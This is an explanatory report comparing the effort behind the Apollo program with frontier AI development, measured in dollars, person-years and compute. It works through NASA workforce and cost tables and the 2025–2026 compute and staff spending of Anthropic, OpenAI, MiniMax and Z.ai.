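# Dollars, researcher-years or compute: measuring the effort behind Apollo and AI

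## What does it mean to measure the effort behind a technology?

The effort behind a technology is the working time, machines, materials and energy that people put into developing it. Historians and economists measure effort to compare projects, and the press now often compares artificial intelligence with the Apollo program.

Apollo was the United States' program to land people on the Moon. NASA ran it from 1960 to 1973 and completed six landings. AI companies have a comparable goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though companies word the definition differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its purpose as developing "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the public.

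AI is a much larger effort than Apollo in dollars. *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, from The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration, puts Apollo at $309 billion in 2025 dollars. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* cites a Reuters figure of nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013, about five times as much. But Apollo had the larger workforce, with about 400,000 people at its peak. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 4,500 staff in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed.

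Some of that contrast arises because the $1.6 trillion covers a whole industry over more than a decade, while the 4,500 people work at one company. Most of it remains when OpenAI's spending in a single year is compared with Apollo's at its peak. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Apollo's most expensive year came to roughly $42 billion after inflation, based on figures in The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. OpenAI's spending was therefore about four-fifths of Apollo's peak, but its staff was about one-ninetieth the size.

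### Prices, quantities and results

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so equal sums can buy different amounts of labour. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year, who cost £258 million, mostly in salaries and share awards. An employer paying £50,000 a head could have hired more than 5,000 people with that money. Whether the two payrolls represent equal effort depends on whether pay tracks what a person contributes, and it does so only loosely. For example, if a company pays partly in shares and its share price triples, the same week's work can cost it far more.

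Prices have also moved in opposite directions for rockets and for computing. Apollo cost $25.8 billion in the money of its day. The Planetary Society used NASA's index of aerospace prices to convert that to $309 billion, a twelvefold increase that reflects only higher prices. Computing has become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described costs falling sharply as chips and software improve, while usage grows even faster, so total spending rises. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's demand for coal. When the price of a good falls and total spending on it rises, the quantity bought grows faster than the spending.

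Effort is an input and progress is an output, so they have to be measured separately. A tutor who guessed students' hours of study from their exam grades would wrongly conclude that every good student had worked hard. Anyone who judges the effort behind a technology by how impressive the technology is makes the same mistake. Apollo's input and output also fell in different years. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and declined as the work shifted from research and development to production and operations.

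The research institute Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for AI in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*. Compute and labor are the inputs that companies scale up to improve their technology, while revenue and usage track its effect on the world. Popular statistics often mix inputs and outputs. For example, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) highlights Anthropic's revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which divides an output by an input. That ratio is a fair measure of how much the company sells with few people, but a poor measure of the effort going into building AGI.

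### What a budget buys

The *labor share* of a project's budget is the fraction that pays people. The rest pays for equipment, materials, buildings, energy and suppliers' profits. A hairdressing salon has a high labor share and a car-rental firm a low one. AI companies are closer to the car-rental firm. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reported that at the three companies it examined (Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), compute cost more than salaries, marketing and all other spending combined. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed compute, distribution and capital as what the company needed to meet demand for its products.

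Labor is measured in *person-years*, each equal to one person working for one year. A *researcher-year* is the same unit for a researcher. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) sets international rules for this kind of counting. A university lecturer who teaches for half the year and runs experiments for the other half counts as one person in a headcount, but supplies only half a researcher-year, or half of what the manual calls a full-time equivalent. The manual also separates researchers from technicians and supporting staff. That distinction matters for AI companies because a figure like OpenAI's 4,500 is a total. The company meant to put most of its new hires into product development, engineering, research and sales, and only some of those people will do research.

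*Compute* means computing work, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, or the capacity of hardware to do that work. A phone uses compute when it sharpens a photograph. The two senses are related in the same way as kilowatt-hours and kilowatts. An electric heater has a fixed rating, and how much heat it gives depends on how long it stays on. Epoch AI expresses capacity in multiples of one widely used chip, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the chip's specified speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in eight binary digits. One H100 running at that speed for a day would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

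Only part of a company's compute goes into making better models. This part, called *research compute*, goes to experiments and to training, the process that shapes a model from data. The other large use is inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the final training run, which produces the released model, takes a minority of research compute spending.

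*Capital expenditure* is spending on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Accountants record it when the things are bought, not as they wear out. A family that buys a $30,000 car and drives it for ten years has $30,000 of capital expenditure in the first year and none in the next nine, even if it drives the same distance every year. A family that takes taxis has no capital expenditure at all. Many AI companies are like the second family, because they rent their compute from cloud firms that own the data centers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database therefore records what AI companies pay for compute each year and leaves out the upfront cost of building. Adding a cloud firm's purchase of a chip to an AI company's rent for the same chip would count the chip twice.

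Industry totals usually measure capital expenditure, and they produce the most startling numbers. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Goddard, 2026) quotes, from the Wall Street Journal, a Brookings Institution projection of $10.3 trillion for data centers and related infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That total is far too broad to measure effort toward AGI because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, the leading companies do not use much of the world's AI compute. Commitments, by contrast, cover future spending. Anthropic's $637 billion of computing commitments, which Fried also reported, is about twice the whole cost of Apollo, but it will be spent over many years, and some of the machines it will pay for may not exist yet.

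*Embodied labor* is the work that suppliers' employees do to make the goods a project buys. A café's payroll includes the person who makes the sandwich but not the farmer or the miller, though the café paid for their work in the price of the bread. Staff counts for AI companies also leave out suppliers' employees. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff, which excludes, for example, part-time contractors who prepare data. It warns that a staff count is not an exact measure of the labor a company procures, because companies differ in what they outsource. Apollo's 400,000 workers included the employees of NASA's contractors, while OpenAI's 4,500 leaves out everyone who designs its chips or pours concrete for its data centers. The Wall Street Journal article that Goddard quoted credits the AI build-out with hundreds of thousands of jobs, so part of the gap between AI and Apollo comes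 from counting contractors' employees for Apollo but not for AI.

### Two projects with the same budget

Two invented projects, Crew and Rack, each spend $1 billion in a year. Crew spends 80% on wages and 20% on machines, while Rack spends 30% on wages and 70% on machines. At both projects, a worker costs $200,000 a year and a machine costs $100,000. Crew therefore has 4,000 workers and 2,000 machines, and Rack has 1,500 workers and 7,000 machines. The projects are the same size measured in dollars, but Crew is 2.7 times as large as Rack measured in workers, and Rack is 3.5 times as large as Crew measured in machines.

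Then the price of a machine halves. If both projects keep buying what they bought before, Crew's bill drops to $900 million and Rack's to $650 million. Crew is now 38% larger in dollars, although neither project's staff or machines have changed. If both instead keep their old budgets and divide them in the same proportions, they are still equal in dollars, even though Rack now has 14,000 machines, twice as many as before.

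| | Crew, dollars | Rack, dollars | Crew, people | Rack, people | Crew, machines | Rack, machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $1 billion | $1 billion | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Machines at half price, same purchases | $0.9 billion | $0.65 billion | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Machines at half price, same budgets | $1 billion | $1 billion | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 14,000 |

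The Jevons pattern would differ from both cases. If cheaper machines led Rack to buy 21,000 of them, three times the original number, its budget would rise to $1.35 billion. Its spending would grow by 35% and its machine count by 200%, while its staff would stay the same size.

Equal pay was a convenient assumption, but it does not fit AI companies. Anthropic's staff cost $107,000 per worker each month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), or about $1.28 million a year. If Rack paid at that rate, its $300 million wage bill would cover about 230 people instead of 1,500. Crew would then have 17 times as many people as Rack, though the two would still be tied in dollars.

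Counting embodied labor, the work that went into making the machines, narrows Crew's lead by contrast. If pay is equal again, machines sell at their original prices, and half of each machine's price pays wages of $200,000 a year at the firms that made it, then each machine contains a quarter of a person-year. Crew's total becomes 4,500 person-years and Rack's 3,250, which cuts Crew's lead from 2.7 times to 1.4. If machine prices then fall, the effect on these totals depends on the reason. If the makers accepted a smaller profit, each machine still contains a quarter of a person-year. If they learned to build it with half the work, it contains an eighth, and Rack's total falls even though it has the same machines.

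### Why a forecast needs a common unit

One way to forecast AGI is to look at past projects of similar size and see how often and how quickly they reached their goals. This requires a common measure of size, and the choice of measure affects which projects count as similar. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, cost roughly $36 billion in today's money according to TechRadar, and OpenAI spent nearly that much in 2025 alone. AI companies already work at the scale of the largest crash programs in history if size is measured in dollars, but a forecaster who counts staff would compare them with much smaller organizations, which may have quite different records of success.

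The unit also changes how fast the effort appears to grow. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000 in 2026, less than a doubling. Its compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. These periods don't match exactly, but the growth rates differ too much for that to explain the gap. Suppose AGI will take ten times the present yearly effort, a threshold chosen only for the arithmetic. If the staff plan represents a year's growth and all three rates hold, OpenAI would reach that threshold in about four years measured by staff, about two years by compute spending and about twenty months by computing power.

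## Who and what did Apollo's money pay for?

The evidence suggests that about three-fifths of Apollo's money paid people, counting suppliers' employees, but that scientists and engineers received only about a fifth of it. This is a weaker claim than the usual account, in which most of the money went to engineers and technicians. The difference matters to anyone converting Apollo's dollars into staff, or its staff into dollars.

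### What the program cost, item by item

Apollo's cost is hard to establish. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) describes undated notes from a meeting at which cost estimators tried to agree on a total. They found the data "extremely sketchy", with typical discrepancies of 15% to 20%. Dreier rebuilt the accounts year by year from the budgets NASA sent to Congress, each of which recorded what the agency had committed two years earlier. The result was $25.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation, which is within 1.6% of the total NASA gave Congress in 1973. Estimates of about $20 billion include only Apollo's direct costs and leave out the buildings, the civil servants and the tracking network.

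| Category | Cost, 1960–1973 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicles | $9.4 billion | 36% |
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | 31% |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | 20% |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | 12% |
| Total | $25.8 billion | |

Three machines account for about half of Apollo's total cost. The Saturn V rocket cost $6.6 billion, the command and service module that carried astronauts to lunar orbit and back cost $3.8 billion, and the lunar module that landed them cost $2.4 billion.

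These categories show what NASA was building, but not who received the money. A dollar under "spacecraft" might have gone to a designer's pay, sheet metal or a contractor's profit. Salaries are listed explicitly in only one line, and only for civil servants.

### Whose payroll?

Few of Apollo's workers were on NASA's own payroll. By fiscal year 1962, NASA was spending 90% of its money on outside goods and services, according to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976). Its account for running its own centers, which covered staff pay and other costs, came to $578 million in fiscal 1965, or 11% of that year's $5.09 billion in spending. An analyst who looked only at NASA's payroll would put labor at about a tenth of spending and conclude that the agency mostly bought hardware, which is true in a sense. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) likewise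 describes salaries as a small item next to contracted hardware.

More than 500 contractors provided the hardware, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. For the Saturn V, Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third, while IBM supplied the instruments. More than 250 subcontractors worked under these and the other Saturn contractors. With a few exceptions, NASA's own scientists and engineers planned the work, wrote guidelines and supervised.

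Supervising contractors could take a great deal of labor. When the Saturn second stage ran into trouble, NASA engineers in Alabama took apart every stage that North American delivered. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told them to stop and trust American industry. One engineer responded by showing him a rag the team had found inside the hardware. As a compromise, they agreed to spend 10% of NASA's funding on in-house expertise, which included checking contractors' work.

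NASA's workforce grew from about 10,000 civil servants in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Van Nimmen and colleagues give approximate workforce figures for every June.

| June | NASA | Contractors | Total | Of whom scientists and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
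| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 75,000 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 248,300 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 309,100 | 79,300 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 246,200 | 65,100 |

Not all of this was new effort, because more than 4,000 people joined NASA in July 1960 in a single transfer from the Army, where many of them were already building rockets. By June 1968, a year before the first landing, the workforce had shrunk 40% from its peak.

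These totals cover all of NASA, including weather satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics. The figure of 400,000 people usually given for Apollo, including by Smithsonian magazine, is close to NASA's entire workforce in 1965 and 1966. The Planetary Society estimates that three of every five dollars in the space program went to Apollo and related programs. Applying that share to the 1965 workforce gives about 247,000 people. NASA counted 69% of its workforce that year, or about 285,000 people, under its manned-flight office. That group includes people working on Gemini, the two-person flights that prepared for Apollo, but leaves out tracking staff who also supported Apollo. Apollo's workforce therefore probably peaked at between 250,000 and 285,000 people.

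### Engineers, technicians and everyone else

Van Nimmen and colleagues also break down the workforce by type of employer. Multiplying their percentages by the June 1965 totals gives the following approximate numbers.

| Employer, June 1965 | Workers | Scientists and engineers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 34,300 | 13,500 | 39% |
| Prime contractors and subcontractors | 277,000 | 62,000 | 22% |
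| Makers of materials and supplies | 85,000 | 6,800 | 8% |
| Universities and nonprofits* | 7,000 | 2,700 | 38% |
| Service contractors | 7,000 | 800 | 11% |

*Without the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

About one worker in five was a scientist or engineer. NASA counted only people whose professional technical work called for a four-year college major in engineering or in the physical, life or mathematical sciences. Levine notes that it was unclear where computer programmers belonged.

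The other four-fifths are harder to sort by occupation. NASA classified its own employees this way, and in June 1965 it had about 32,700 permanent staff, including 9,200 administrators and clerks. Subtracting those and the scientists and engineers leaves roughly 10,000 technicians and tradespeople, such as drafters, inspectors and machinists. For contractors, the tables only separate scientists and engineers from everyone else, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 304,000 were technicians and how many assembled parts, typed or poured concrete. NASA's own proportions are a poor guide for contractors, because NASA ran laboratories and its contractors ran factories.

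### How much of the money was pay?

Dreier records dollars and people separately, as do Van Nimmen and colleagues, so neither source splits NASA's spending into wages and everything else. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace and the U.S. Economy* tabulates payroll and materials as percentages of aerospace firms' shipments, but that industry also built airliners and weapons. *Impact of the space program on a local economy* (Miernyk, Bonner and colleagues, 1967) used input-output analysis, which follows each purchase back through the industries that supplied it, but it covered only one local economy. An exact payroll share for Apollo would require the accounts of all its contractors.

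Dividing spending by workforce can set a limit on average pay, though. NASA spent $5.09 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 1965, when its workforce averaged about 395,000, taking the midpoint of the June counts at the start and end of the year. That is $12,900 per worker. In the next fiscal year, when spending peaked at $5.93 billion, the figure was $14,700. Single years are unreliable because NASA often paid for work long after contractors had done it. Pooling the eight fiscal years from 1961 to 1968 reduces the problem and gives $29.9 billion for 2.1 million person-years, or about $14,200 each. That sum had to cover metal, electricity, rent and the contractor's profit as well as the worker's pay.

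No pay series for Apollo's contractors is at hand, but there are some yardsticks:

- The average household had $5,700 a year in 1961, by Dreier's figures.
- NASA's own staff cost more. Its account for salaries and expenses came to $91 million in fiscal 1960, when it had about 9,700 employees, or $9,400 each. That sum included running costs, so average pay was lower.
- At the top, the 1958 law that created NASA capped pay for specially appointed staff at $19,000, with up to ten people allowed $21,000.

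The wider workforce had a smaller share of scientists and engineers than NASA, which would pull its average pay below $9,400. But federal pay rose in the 1960s, and industry paid more than government for the same skills. Levine reports that executives who left NASA or its predecessor for industry typically gained $1,000 to $3,000 a year. An average of $7,000 to $10,000 per worker seems reasonable. Pay would then be 49% of the $14,200 at the low end, 60% at the $8,500 midpoint and 70% at the high end.

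This labor share is broad because NASA's count includes the makers of materials and supplies, who were about a fifth of the workforce in 1965. Counting only the people who worked for NASA, its contractors, its subcontractors and the universities lowers the middle estimate to just under half.

Scientists and engineers cannot have received most of the money. If all 86,100 of them had earned $19,000 in 1965, their pay would have come to $1.64 billion, less than a third of NASA's spending that year. At a likelier $13,000, it would have been $1.12 billion, or 22%. For engineers and technicians together to have received more than half, technicians would have had to earn another $1.4 billion. At $8,000 each, that would have taken nearly 180,000 technicians, more than half of all the workers who were not scientists or engineers. The usual claim that engineers and technicians received more than half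 holds only if "technician" includes machinists, assemblers and many of the people at firms that supplied parts and materials.

### Launch pads, test stands and the labor inside them

The money not spent on pay went to materials, energy, equipment and profit, and a good deal of it was for building facilities. NASA committed $2.5 billion to construction in its first decade. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida, with its 36-story building for assembling rockets, cost $898 million, and the Mississippi Test Facility, set up to support development of the Saturn rockets, cost $266 million. NASA also built a center near Houston for spacecraft design and mission control, and tracking stations as far away as Mexico and Australia. Most of this spending came early, with construction averaging 17% of NASA's appropriations through fiscal 1964 and 2% over the next four years.

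Contractors also used NASA's money to expand their own plants and equipment. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) found that the research NASA's contractors performed raised value added, employment and capital in space-related manufacturing. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Kantor said that jobs and capital both grew by 35% to 50% at the firms that received the money.

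Computing appears in the record mostly as equipment and services. NASA bought instruments for the Saturn from IBM, and its centers hired outside firms for programming and data processing. That work counted as labor, though the firms employed the people who did it.

Unlike the buildings, most of the flight hardware was used up in a single mission. Grumman built more than a dozen lunar modules, six of which landed on the Moon. Smithsonian magazine published photographs of the work at Grumman's plant in New York State, where employees installed wire bundles, plumbing and thermal shields in one craft after another. NASA's accounts recorded the lunar modules as purchases, but much of the money paid for those employees' time.

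That time is embodied labor, and even concrete contains a lot of it. In June 1964 about 66,000 people were working on NASA's facilities, 39,000 of them making materials and supplies. NASA spent $1.54 billion on construction over the three fiscal years from 1964 to 1966. If the number of workers each June held for the whole year, that money paid for about 163,000 person-years, at $9,500 each. Average pay was $8,500, so nearly all of the cost of the launch pads and test stands went to wages. NASA's counts are approximate and its payments lagged behind the work, so the true share may be lower, but wages clearly made up most of the cost.

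Suppliers have suppliers of their own, so there is no natural place to stop counting. Every payment ends up as wages, profits, rents, interest or taxes if it is traced far enough back. The 60% figure therefore covers the labor that NASA chose to count, and counting more levels of suppliers would raise it.

### Apollo's person-years

The same tables can be used to estimate Apollo's total labor. If each June count stands for that year's average, the nine counts from 1960 to 1968 add up to 2.25 million person-years for NASA as a whole. The workforce had fallen to about 150,000 by 1971. A straight line between the 1968 and 1971 figures gives 214,000 for 1969 and 182,000 for 1970. Assuming the workforce stayed at 150,000 through 1973, which is probably too high, brings the total to 3.1 million person-years.

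Apollo's part of that depends on how one divides it:

- **By spending.** Apollo cost $25.8 billion of the $49.4 billion that The Planetary Society gives for NASA from 1960 to 1973. Applying that 52% to the workforce gives 1.6 million person-years.
- **By cost per worker.** Dividing $25.8 billion by $14,200 gives 1.8 million. This may be slightly high, because cost per worker was rising by the end of the 1960s.
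- **By staff.** The manned-flight office had about two-thirds of the workforce from 1964 to 1968. Applying that share to every year gives 2.1 million, which is too high for Apollo alone because it includes Gemini and other crewed programs.

A reasonable middle estimate is 1.8 million. Excluding the makers of materials and supplies, again taken as about a fifth of the total, would lower it to roughly 1.4 million.

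Unpaid overtime, by contrast, means that Apollo's spending understates the work done. George Skurla, who directed Grumman's lunar module work at Cape Canaveral, estimated that NASA paid for no more than about 70% of the human effort in Apollo. If that had been true everywhere, the program would have absorbed the equivalent of about 2.6 million ordinary person-years. But Skurla was describing the crews at the center of the schedule pressure, and people making cable or cement are unlikely to have worked the same hours.

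Scientists and engineers made up 23% of NASA's person-years from 1960 to 1968. Applying that share to 1.8 million person-years gives about 420,000 years of scientific and engineering work. According to Levine, NASA's programs needed 5.4% of all the scientists and engineers the United States required in 1965. Not all of NASA's scientists and engineers did research. NASA's definition included people who directed technical work as well as those who performed it, so an engineer who spent the year checking a contractor's valves counted the same as one who designed them.

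## What does AI money buy, and for how many people?

NASA spent about a tenth of its money in 1965 on running its own centers, and payroll made up about a tenth of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026. NASA's contractors used the money they received to hire several hundred thousand people, while Anthropic's biggest suppliers rented it computers.

How much of the money spent on AI goes to machines rather than people depends on whose spending one counts. Cloud companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, rent some of that capacity for tens of billions and use only part of it for research.

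### What the cloud companies build

The largest sums in AI are the capital expenditure of the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the biggest clouds, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April 2026 Axios expected them to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. Total AI capital expenditure was heading for an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion, about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of this money goes to leases and power contracts for future data centers, so it buys no computing yet.

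Chips and the servers that hold them account for most of the cost of a new data center. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a data center drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and that about $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia. That is roughly 60% to 70% of the cost. The rest must cover the land, the building, cooling, electrical plant and other suppliers' equipment.

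Electricity is a small running cost, only about 3% to 6% of the rent for an AI chip. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100 chips, or 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American industry pays, an hour's power for one chip costs about 9 cents. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting this kind of chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

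### Who uses the chips

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100 equivalents each of the five largest had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that about 16 million were running worldwide at that time, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. Each developer's share is its number divided by that total.

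| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
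| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to 51%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because each lab shares chips with a parent company that has other uses for them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs large models to choose what people see on Instagram. Smaller AI companies, image and video generators, and robotics and biology models use much of the rest.

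The frontier developers' share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they had taken over the rest, they could grow only as fast as the world built data centers.

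### What the developers spend

Developers' own budgets measure the effort going into AGI better than industry totals do, but few developers publish accounts. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's costs for 2025 from press reports. The Information reported a projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI counts as research compute. With a gross margin of 40%, serving customers would have cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

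The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which list staff costs separately.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
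| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), with other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Compute made up 57% of costs at MiniMax, 62% at Z.ai and 70% at Anthropic. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. That is a little under half of its $34 billion in total costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds a similar share in OpenAI's accounts, where close to half of all costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors.

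The figures for Anthropic were estimates, but the company has since published numbers that allow a check. It spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would require another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. The estimate fits, since Anthropic spent about $2.0 billion in the third quarter and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

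### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.86 billion that quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second. That is an annual rate of about $39 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at fourfold a year.

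Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the same quarter. The following breakdown combines that total with the $1.7 billion that Kabir reported for employee compensation.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 56% |
| Employee compensation | $1.7 billion | 10% |
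| Matching employees' donations | $2.0 billion | 11% |
| Everything else | about $4 billion | 23% |

Kabir's figure of nearly $107,000 per worker per month is the $1.7 billion divided by three months and by the 5,300 employees at the end of September. There were probably fewer employees earlier in the quarter, so the true average was probably higher.

What the $1.7 billion includes matters more. It can't include the donation program, which alone cost $2.0 billion. It's less clear whether it includes share-based pay, but the accounts limit how much difference that could make. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, was 15% of its $17 billion in revenue, or about $2.5 billion. The unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. Subtracting the donations from the $3.1 billion gap leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay.

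Kabir discusses pay packages that combine salaries, stock and benefits, so the $1.7 billion probably includes the shares. If so, shares made up nearly two-thirds of it, and cash pay and benefits came to about $450,000 a year per employee. If the figure excludes them, staff cost $2.8 billion in total, or 16% of expenses. Also counting the donations as pay would raise that to 27%, though that money goes to charities, not employees.

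The $4 billion for everything else includes the cut that cloud companies take from sales, over which Anthropic has little control. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost. If Anthropic recorded only what it received, its total costs would be lower and compute would be a larger share of them. Leaving out donations and share-based pay also raises compute's share, to 68% of the quarter's costs.

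High prices also account for part of the compute bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Compute spending rose 78% from the second quarter to the third, but the amount of computing probably rose by less.

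Anthropic has committed to far more. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the amended filing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is nearly twice the third quarter's annual rate. Some of the money will go to Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease dedicated data centers that partners build and manage. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent for it at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will therefore take on more of the work that its cloud suppliers now do, but will still own little of the hardware.

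### How much of the compute goes to research

The compute and infrastructure line covers both research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after leaning toward research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research took up 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. Much of this difference comes from how much customers use each company's models. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in half a year, so it had few requests to answer.

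If serving customers had still cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill. That share must therefore have fallen, but the total compute bill doesn't show how much was left for research.

Most research compute is used for work that the public never sees. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

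Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs at the Chinese companies from the number of arithmetic operations:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ operations on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilization and $2.25 per chip-hour, the run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $25 million. It costs $56 million at 15% utilization and $3.00 per chip-hour, and $12 million at 35% and $1.50. The estimates are rough, but final runs would still be a minority of research spending if they had cost twice as much.

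These percentages are shares of spending. Chips are used less fully in experiments than in a final training run, because jobs fail and chips wait between tests. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

These figures suggest that frontier research uses only a small share of the world's AI compute. If all five developers devoted half their compute to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, research used about 3.1 million H100 equivalents, or 19% of the 16 million in operation. If a tenth of that research compute went to final training runs, those runs used about 2% of the total. Counting the industry's whole stock of chips as research equipment would overstate frontier research compute about fivefold.

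The case for calling AI compute-intensive is also strongest in research. Even if every employee had been a researcher, compute would have made up 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. At Anthropic in 2025, it would have made up 59% even if all $2.9 billion for staff and other costs had gone to researchers. Some staff at all three companies work in sales, management or support, so compute's true shares are higher.

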